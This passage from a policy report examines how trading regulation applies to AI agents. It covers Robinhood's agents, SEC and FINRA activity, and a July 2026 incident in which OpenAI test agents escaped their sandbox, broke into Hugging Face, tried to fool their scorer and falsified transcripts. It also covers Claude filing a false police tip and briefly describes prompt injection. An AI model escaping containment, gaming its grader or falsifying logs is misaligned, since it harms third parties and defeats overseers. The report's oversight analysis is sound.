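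Fraud law covers whoever wrote the page, if investigators can find them. The writer deliberately published a lie, which satisfies the scienter requirement. The writer could also have hidden a command in the page telling any agent that read it to buy the shares. This technique, called prompt injection, exploits an agent's difficulty in distinguishing its owner's instructions from other text. Criminals already push up small companies' share prices by using stolen passwords to trade in other people's accounts, and a page that fooled enough agents could have the same effect without a password.

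### Agents that firms use and agents that customers bring

FINRA has given brokers some guidance about agents, but mostly for a different situation. Its report for 2026 was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It was published in December 2025, more than five months before Robinhood's launch. The report for 2027 came out on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can go beyond their intended task and build on facts they have invented, and that firms may struggle to audit them.

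FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs of the agents' actions, and make clear who has the authority to shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, but Robinhood's customers connect agents to trade.

There are good reasons to be stricter with a broker's agent, which might reach thousands of customers' accounts, than with a customer's agent, which can trade in only one. But the contrast is smaller than it looks, because a brokerage has a compliance department and engineers, and is much better able than a typical customer to notice that an agent has gone wrong.

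Robinhood's products also show that the line between a firm's agent and a customer's is not sharp:

| Arrangement | Who supplies the AI | Who sets the goal | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker's agent for its own work | The broker or its vendor | The broker | The broker, under its ordinary duties to supervise |
| Cortex Assistant in Robinhood's app | Robinhood | The customer | Unsettled; Robinhood's terms deny that it gives investment advice |
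| Robinhood Agents in the app | OpenAI or Anthropic, through Robinhood | The customer | Unsettled; Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not advice |
| An outside agent connected through MCP | A company the customer chooses | The customer | The customer, according to Robinhood; the law is untested |

Robinhood's disclaimers fit the outside agents best. In October, its product page still described all the agents as third-party software that it does not control or recommend, although by then it was choosing which models to offer in its app, hosting the agents and connecting them to data. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares the agents' suggestions to advice a customer might get from the internet or a friend. That comparison is weak for an agent inside the app, because the agent can also place the order and thousands of customers can use the same one.

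### What Congress asked

On 23 June, 27 days after the launch, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), they asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July.

The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI companies before the launch, formally approved it, or promised not to take action over it. They also asked whether the SEC had required any funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. Other questions were whether a broker loses any of its obligations when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

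The letter also covers both dangers in the water company example. It asks whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on rumours, manipulated information or prompt injection, and whether it has studied herding among agents trained on similar data. It also asks whether the SEC has sufficient legal powers or Congress needs to act.

The SEC does not appear to have published a reply. Its other activity has been more general. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that examiners' priorities for 2027 include threats from "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and new reviews of brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest. Those reviews would let examiners ask brokers why they treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. The SEC also held a roundtable on AI and machine-readable data on 9 November.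 Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, describes a programme about how market participants use these technologies, their risks and costs, and how the SEC could support them.

### The proposal the SEC had withdrawn

The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to its July 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use to deal with investors. An example is an app that encourages customers to trade often because the broker earns money from each order. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, in the same notice that ended its plan to extend Regulation SCI. Robinhood launched its product less than a year later.

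The SEC's withdrawn proposal on conflicts of interest would not have helped the customer who bought the water company, because the false page was not a conflict of interest and an agent that a customer brings is not the broker's technology. The proposal is more relevant to the agents that Robinhood offers in its app. Robinhood receives payments for its customers' orders, so it may earn more if those agents trade more. The rule could have required Robinhood to check whether its choice of models, default settings or data sources encourages needless trading.

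### Whether the existing duties are enough

One argument for relying on existing duties is that every agent's order passes through a registered broker, which must still control risk, seek a good price and keep records. Atkins sees no need for an entirely new regime for AI. Regulators also generally let people make their own mistakes in self-directed accounts, such as buying the wrong shares after reading a false web page. It is not obvious that regulators should stop people from delegating those decisions to software, especially when the money is in a separate account.

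This argument is convincing for runaway orders. A broker can stop an agent that sends too many orders even if the broker doesn't know why it sent them, and the SEC's case against Knight shows that a broker is responsible for such controls even when nobody meant any harm. The argument is less convincing for bad judgement. People who choose their own shares bear the losses from their mistakes and can learn from them. An agent can repeat a mistake for thousands of customers, who may never find out that they relied on the same page.

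The other side argues that securities law puts no clear duty on the company best placed to prevent the error. The developer largely determines how an agent weighs sources and resists hidden commands. The broker disclaims responsibility for this, and most customers cannot assess it. The House letter says AI companies have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework". If a developer is outside that framework, SEC examiners have no routine way to inspect its tests or ask for its logs, although they could still seek evidence in an investigation.

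Extending financial regulation to every developer would create its own problems. The model that bought the water company's shares may also write essays and plan holidays, and its developer may not know that a customer has connected it to a brokerage account. Treating the developer as an investment adviser would be a bit like registering a search engine because investors use it. The argument for regulation is stronger when a developer supplies a model to a broker that offers it to customers for trading, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Robinhood. The developer then knows that customers will use the model to trade, and the broker can write conditions into the contract.

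A broker also has some power over outside agents. Robinhood runs the server that receives their orders, so it could refuse orders from agents that do not record their sources. This would not require deciding whether developers are investment advisers, which could take a long time. The Husch Blackwell lawyers compare that question to the debate over whether developers of crypto software are liable for how others use it, which produced years of litigation and no definite answer. The SEC may clarify part of the question sooner. Atkins has named several areas for possible rules, including how the legal definitions of brokers and dealers apply to software trading interfaces, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. Such a rule could bring more interfaces under regulation or confirm that some are exempt.

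### The four steps so far

Regulators have a better chance of detecting trouble with these agents than they had with Sarao. Agents at Robinhood trade only in dedicated accounts, so the broker could give regulators a list of those accounts and let them study the trades separately. Whether regulators have asked for such a list is not public. No large loss or market disruption caused by retail agents seems to have been reported. That is only mildly reassuring, because a customer who lost $1,200 might blame the company's bad news and never learn about the false page.

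Regulators have hardly begun to explain the risks. Lawmakers have asked the right questions about herding and manipulated information, but the SEC has not published any analysis of either. No rule has changed. FINRA's suggestions for 2027 are a change in guidance, and they mainly help with agents that firms use themselves. Regulators could already test the existing rules by showing agents a false page in a simulated account and recording which protections take effect.

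Robinhood expanded access from early adopters to all of its customers in about 125 days. The CFTC and the SEC took longer, 147 days, to explain the flash crash, even though they had an obvious crash to investigate.

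## Agents outside finance: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An agent that trades at Robinhood has to send its orders through a registered broker, which can block them and must keep records. Most places where an agent can act have no such intermediary. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies had to reconstruct what had happened from their own records.

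### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from everything else. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

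The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service meant for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the same service, found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, and gained control of some of the company's servers between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that five customer datasets were affected.

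No person told the agents to do this. Part of the explanation is that some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one the models had solved before. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, much as the simulated trading programs earned rewards for moving a benchmark.

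The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. METR's account is more convincing because the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

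### Who noticed, and who could have stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI had several earlier warnings but did not connect its own agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this activity at around that time |
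| 27 June | An alert revealed agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and went public on 16 July |
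| 19–20 July | An alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert triggered by separate activity inside OpenAI led it to the truth, so the timing was partly luck. Hugging Face might have found the connection anyway, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

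OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but its responders, like Knight's staff in 2012, had no clear rule for when to do so. On 5 and 6 July they closed the routes the agents had used without finding out whether there were others, which resembled Knight's response to its test-data mistake. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an experiment if they are paged about a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

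Stopping all the agents took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of research models by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The agents had also left keys and code in the shared service, and on 19 July agents running a different model used them to regain administrator control. A trading firm's kill switch cancels its unexecuted orders, leaving little for another program to pick up. But responders to an incident like this one have to find every running copy and then clean up whatever the agents left behind.

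No public body had a comparable switch or could routinely observe the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement. But police usually look for a person who meant to break in, and Hall has raised the same problem with intent in securities law.

### The records and the people who read them

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so they switched to an open model on their own computers. They still could not tell whose agents had attacked them. The two companies realized they were investigating the same event only when they compared stolen credentials. On an exchange, investigators could have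 started from the code that identifies the trader behind each order.

OpenAI's records were better than a market's audit trail in one way, because they included the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. But the agents tried to falsify them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. Even so, investigators cannot assume that an agent is unable to alter its own log, whereas Sarao, who could mislead other traders, could not alter the exchange's record of his orders.

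Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not of why OpenAI missed the earlier warnings, because the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. According to The Decoder,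 METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, see complete transcripts and run the models themselves. The SEC and the CFTC can demand documents and testimony without a firm's invitation.

### Claude's forms on real websites

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed less serious incidents in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

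One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

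The spam filter limited the damage, but only Anthropic could tell the police that an AI company had sent the tip, and only once it had looked. The company's search for more serious incidents shows that what it finds can depend heavily on where it looks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The search was thorough, but it came after the events, and outsiders would not have known if Anthropic had decided not to search.

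Government testers can lose control of an agent too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also ended live web access in its internal evaluations.

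### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if somebody is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the Hugging Face attack meets these tests.

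The last category is a closer fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify transcripts, and ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a safety control. A duty to report the attack is therefore arguable but far from certain. New York's final law follows California's approach closely, so the same doubt probably applies there. Neither law would cover the false police tip, because it injured nobody and didn't deceive anyone at Anthropic.

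Suppose that the definition had clearly covered the attack and its early signs. The benefit of a report would then have depended on when the clock started:

| OpenAI's discovery | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first security alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, administrator control found | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 23 July | 4 August |

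The 72-hour rule would have produced a report before the break-in on 11 July, but only if the 72 hours were counted from one of the first two dates. The other rule would not have. Even with an early report, a state official would have had to understand it and have the power to act on it within days. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner after finding the link than either rule would have required.

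A federal duty to disclose may be emerging less formally. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorised behaviour by agents and called this "not optional". Such a demand is weaker than a law with a definition, a deadline and a fine.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which are much older and broader legal ideas than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

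OpenAI's own timeline is probably the best support for that argument, since it records two alerts in the two weeks before the attack. The company has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. In response to the suit, a spokesperson said that every major AI lab has identified the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic support this reply, but if every lab knows about the problem, it is also easier to foresee.

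The subpoena may already have produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. The two figures may rest on different definitions, and a clear reporting rule would set a single one.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Bonta is also seeking court orders, which would matter more, as the outside consultant did in Knight's case. The suit is at an early stage, and its allegations are unproven.

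### The four steps, mostly in private hands

Private companies made nearly all of the discoveries. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found the link, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own files. The exception is the British institute, which was reporting on its own test.

OpenAI and METR published their explanations on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The official explanations of the flash crash and Knight's accident took much longer. But OpenAI, the company responsible, wrote its own report and set the limits of METR's. California served its subpoena 79 days after the attack, when both reports were public.

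The organisations that ran the tests have also made the changes in practice. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and now monitors agents' reasoning during training and evaluation as well as in ordinary use. No court has yet ordered these changes, and OpenAI could relax them without asking a regulator.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate is useful, but it is based on an attack the company had already studied. OpenAI's early July repair faced a harder test because the agents were still looking for a way out, and they were back on the internet within two days.

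## Which lessons carry over to general agents and which mislead

How far the lessons of trading regulation apply to an agent seems to depend more on the channel it acts through than on how clever it is, and a general-purpose agent may use several channels in one afternoon. An agent trading through Robinhood is subject to pre-trade controls and trading halts. Neither could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they never sent an order to a broker.

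### How long each lesson took

The times in this table all run from the event, and some events led to more than one response.

| Event | Response | Explanation | Rule | First real test | What became of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1987 | Market-wide halts | 81 days | 1 year | 10 years | Exchanges rewrote it in 1997, 1998 and 2012 |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Price bands for single shares | 147 days | 2 years | 5 years | In force, with later changes |
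| Flash crash | Consolidated Audit Trail | 147 days | 2 years, then 12 to build | No crash to reconstruct yet | The SEC cut the budget and proposes to run the trail itself |
| Flash crash | European rules on algorithms | 147 days | Almost 8 years | 12 years | In force, with new guidance in 2026 |
| Flash crash | CFTC rules on algorithms | 147 days | Proposed after 5½ years, never adopted | None | Withdrawn in 2020 |
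| Knight, August 2012 | Regulation SCI for large brokers | 441 days | Proposed after 10½ years, never adopted | None | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Halts of 24 August 2015 | Better reopenings and opening bands | 127 days | Up to 4½ years | 4½ years | In force |
| Citigroup's sale, May 2022 | ESMA guidance on controls | 2 years | Almost 4 years | None yet | Not binding |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None from a regulator | 44 days | None yet | None yet | California has sued OpenAI |

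Robinhood's agents are not in the table because nothing has visibly gone wrong with them.

Explanations have not become quicker. The Brady task force took 81 days to explain the 1987 crash, and British regulators took two years to explain one bank trader's mistake. The comparison is rough because an enforcement case has to establish that somebody broke a rule, and a reconstruction of a crash does not. The company whose agents caused the damage produced the fastest explanation.

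American regulators did better with exchanges than with trading firms. Exchanges revised their rules for halting trading several times, but the CFTC withdrew its proposed rules for algorithmic traders, and the SEC withdrew its plan to bring large brokers under Regulation SCI. The Market Access Rule does bind brokers, but the SEC had proposed it before the flash crash. This is a discouraging precedent for general-purpose agents, because they have no exchange and regulators would have to start with firms.

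The long wait for a real test matters more for AI than it did for trading halts. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks the latest AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, it would grow 64-fold in two years, the time between the flash crash and the introduction of price bands for single shares. That extrapolation is unreliable, but even much slower growth would leave regulators testing a rule on systems quite unlike the ones they wrote it for.

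### What made learning possible in trading

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who has studied trading programs for more than a decade, suggests in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023) that AI succeeded early in trading partly because a program connects to a market through a simple stream of buy and sell orders. This simplicity also helped regulators, because a trading program affects the market only by placing, changing or cancelling orders, and every order has a price, quantity, time and owner.

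Because orders reach the market through a broker, the SEC could require brokers to check them first. The harm appeared in prices, which everyone accepted as a measure, and nobody disputed that one cent was the wrong price for a share in Accenture. The harm usually appeared within minutes and could sometimes be reversed. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, at a cost of about 7 percent of its position.

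Investigators also had records that the traders could not change, although in 2010 these were scattered and hard to combine. Regulators could usually hold a licensed firm responsible. The SEC could make Knight hire a consultant, and the PRA could make Citigroup appoint an outside reviewer, because both firms needed the regulators' permission to stay in business.

Regulators had to create some of these conditions. Until 2011 some clients' orders bypassed the broker's checks, and until 2024 there was no complete common record for American shares and options. So although general-purpose agents have no such mandatory check or common record today, that does not prove that nobody can build one.

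Even with these advantages, regulators took almost five years to catch Navinder Sarao, because they learned most from obvious failures. A general-purpose agent that quietly misuses someone's data would resemble Sarao's case more than Knight's, so the trading record may overstate how fast regulators would learn about such misuse.

### Seven tools and two kinds of agent

Suppose a bakery owner gives an agent a browser, an email account and a payment card, and asks it to find a cheaper flour supplier. In one afternoon the agent emails the bakery's current prices to twelve mills, cancels the existing contract, and pays a £3,000 deposit to a fake supplier with a convincing website. The table compares this agent with one that can only trade in a brokerage account.

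| Tool | What it depends on | Brokerage agent | Bakery agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Harmful actions pass a gate and are unusually large | Holds for oversized orders | Holds for large payments only |
| Kill switch | One switch stops everything and leaves little behind | Holds | Holds only in part |
| Market halt | Harm moves a public price, and every venue obeys | Holds | Fails |
| Audit trail | Someone other than the agent keeps a linked record | Holds for orders, not for reasons | Fails for now |
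| Executive certification | The signer's staff have tested the controls | Doubtful | Often no licensed firm to sign |
| Testing before use | The system behaves the same way afterwards | Doubtful | Weaker still |
| Ban based on intent | A person meant to do it | Fails if nobody did | Fails if nobody did |

The description of the brokerage agent fits agents inside Robinhood's app better than outside agents, which the customer may also have connected to an email account. An outside agent with email access could send the balances of all the customer's Robinhood accounts to a stranger without placing an order.

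A pre-trade limit compares a number with a threshold. This lesson has already carried over to payments. A £2,000 limit on the bakery's card would have blocked the deposit, and Robinhood requires a spending limit on its credit card for agents. Emails have no comparable number to check. The message that cancelled the flour contract was short and ordinary, but it may cost the bakery more than the deposit. A limit on the number of messages would stop an agent that sent thousands, but it would not have stopped that one.

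A kill switch works well at a broker because once the customer disconnects the agent and the broker cancels its open orders, a copy of the agent running elsewhere cannot trade. Disconnecting the bakery's agent would stop further emails but would not recall those already sent. If the agent had sent one every ten seconds for 45 minutes, as long as Knight's router ran, it would have sent 270. Knight could sell its unwanted shares at a loss, but the bakery cannot undo the disclosure of its price list. The switch may also leave copies running. OpenAI found another version of its research model still running six days after it thought it had shut the whole family down.

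Trading halts apply to a brokerage agent as they do to any other trader on the exchange, but outside the markets there is often no price to trigger them. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has warned that agents may move bank deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If agents for a million of a bank's customers each moved £2,000 after the same headline, the bank would lose £2 billion in deposits, even if no shares traded. A regulator could freeze withdrawals, but frightened depositors expect a freeze and try to get their money out first. The evidence is now mostly against this kind of rush, known as a magnet effect, for 15-minute halts in share trading. The effect would probably be much stronger for deposits, because people need the money to pay their bills.

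The Consolidated Audit Trail joins different firms' reports of an order into one history. Records of the bakery's afternoon would be scattered across the AI company, the email provider, the card issuer and the fake supplier, with no common identifier to link them. The SEC had roughly this problem in 2010, but here no single regulator can demand all of the records. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The FCA plans a framework that covers agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). This could identify agents as the coded customer number identifies traders. It would not establish why an agent acted, and the agent's own transcript may not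 either, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some of theirs.

The Knight case showed that a chief executive's certification is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A broker's chief executive can reasonably certify that the firm blocks oversized orders from agents, but not that the agents choose sensible shares. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI strategies went wrong. The bakery has no head of trading, and the company that built its agent may not hold a financial licence.

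Britain has a legal way to fill part of this gap. Under its Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury can place a technology supplier under financial regulators' oversight if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. Breeden (2026) confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury had not designated any company by 1 April 2026, more than a year after regulators published the rules. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal (2026). A minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions that year. But the regime addresses disruption to services that financial firms buy, so it would not help a bakery whose agent ran without interruption and made bad choices.

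Testing before use is the tool most likely to mislead. Breeden warned in her speech that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI's agents searched for information about how their test was scored, which is a related reason to doubt test results. A developer may also replace the model behind an agent after someone has tested the agent. ESMA tells trading firms to consider new tests after such a change, but a retail customer has no test to repeat.

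Testing agents one at a time is also limited because safe agents can combine into an unsafe system, as Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Testing each of them alone would have covered none of the roughly 720,000 possible pairs. Regulators could have learned this from the flash crash, when the fund's program worked as its owner intended and the trouble came from how others traded around it.

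Bans based on intent are weak against both trading algorithms and general-purpose agents, because either can do harm that nobody intended. Wellman calls this an "AI loophole". The loophole does not protect people who deliberately use an agent to cheat. For example, whoever wrote the bakery's fake supplier page committed ordinary fraud.

The lessons carry over best where an agent spends money, because each payment has an amount, passes through a bank or card issuer, and leaves a record outside the agent's control. They apply poorly to email and web browsing, and a regulator that judged the bakery's agent by its card limit would miss two of its three mistakes.

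### Atkins and the long line of tools

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argues from history that AI does not need an entirely new regulatory regime. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he places AI in a line of tools that runs from the telegraph and the ticker tape to the electronic order book. He concedes that opaque models make decisions harder to understand, that errors could spread quickly if many firms use the same tools, and that criminals could do more damage with AI. But he holds that the principles stay the same, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use.

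Atkins's model is Regulation ATS, the SEC's rules for alternative trading systems. When electronic trading systems spread in the late 1990s, SEC staff first dealt with them through no-action letters, which tell a firm that staff will not recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. After several years the SEC wrote rules that let these systems register as brokers instead of as full exchanges. He thinks this is the right order, with room to develop first, then guidance, and finally rules designed for the technology.

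Regulation ATS is a good precedent for learning before writing rules. The SEC learned about trading systems before it wrote the regulation because firms that wanted no-action letters had to explain their businesses to it. It is unclear whether the SEC learned about Robinhood's agents this way, since it does not appear to have answered House Democrats' questions about the launch. If no firm had to describe its product first, the SEC delayed writing rules without getting the information that made the earlier delay useful.

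The precedent set by Regulation ATS also had a drawback. By 2010, trading was too scattered across venues for the SEC to fully reconstruct that year's flash crash. The regulation was only one cause of the scattering, and competition between venues also lowered costs for investors. But flexible rules for new venues would have worked better with a common record of trading from the start.

Wellman describes trading algorithms as the first widespread use of autonomous agents in an important field, so securities regulators were dealing with autonomy long before 2026. Itay Goldstein, one of the economists behind the experiments on collusion, sees the history differently. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that AI can act autonomously, which earlier technologies could not. That distinguishes AI from the telegraph and the ticker tape, but less clearly from trading algorithms.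 However, regulators had not dealt with autonomous programs that could also write emails and browse the web.

Atkins was talking about securities markets, where the cases on runaway orders mostly support his principle that "firms remain responsible". The SEC held Knight responsible without having to ask what kind of software had failed. The principle is harder to apply to an outside agent at Robinhood, which says the customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders. If the customer deploys the agent, the principle does not cover it. Atkins also warns against forcing new technology into existing categories, and treating an agent's choices as the customer's own arguably does that.

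### Breeden and the market-wide kill switch

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026 that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also said it was unrealistic to expect a human to check everything an agent did. In her view, regulators need to ask both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together.

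The cases support her on human checks. Citigroup's trader went ahead with a single sale despite 711 warnings in one window. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 percent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control, according to Business Quarter. In overlapping categories, about 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. A person can still check the recommendations of an agent that supports decisions, but the more an agent does alone, the more a human check resembles the warnings that Citigroup's trader passed over.

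Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for use "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Her governor, Andrew Bailey, went further three months later. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported his call for a kill switch on 30 September.

A market-wide switch could mean one that stops all trading, which exchanges have had since 1988. These halts work because nobody has to know why prices are falling. A switch that responded only to faulty AI would require someone to identify the cause during the crash, and regulators needed months to explain the 2010 crash. Keeping the trigger tied to prices would be safer, but price triggers can be too slow when agents all sell at once. They were too slow in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where automatic limits outside the language model worked better.

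Stopping only the AI traders could remove trading that the market needs. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in some funds while the shares those funds held kept trading, and dealers could no longer bring the funds' prices back into line with the shares'. If agents were doing much of the buying as well as the selling, a switch that removed them all could leave the market with fewer buyers when it most needed them. The exchange or broker would also have to know which orders came from agents. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents make that possible for its customers, but a hedge fund's orders don't show whether an agent placed them.

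Breeden suggested that designers might build public policy goals into trading agents' objectives. The spoofing experiment by Cartea and colleagues gives this some support, because changing one penalty changed how much a program spoofed. But that penalty was a number in a narrow program. An instruction to a language model to "avoid destabilising the market" would be much harder to check, because the model would have to interpret it.

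Her case is stronger for payments than for trading. She asked how customers can safely authorise an agent to make many transactions, and who should pay when one of them is wrong. Regulators can't answer either question from the trading cases. Everyone agreed that Knight and Citigroup had not meant to make their trades, whereas the bakery's owner did ask for a new supplier.

### Wellman and trading as a test case

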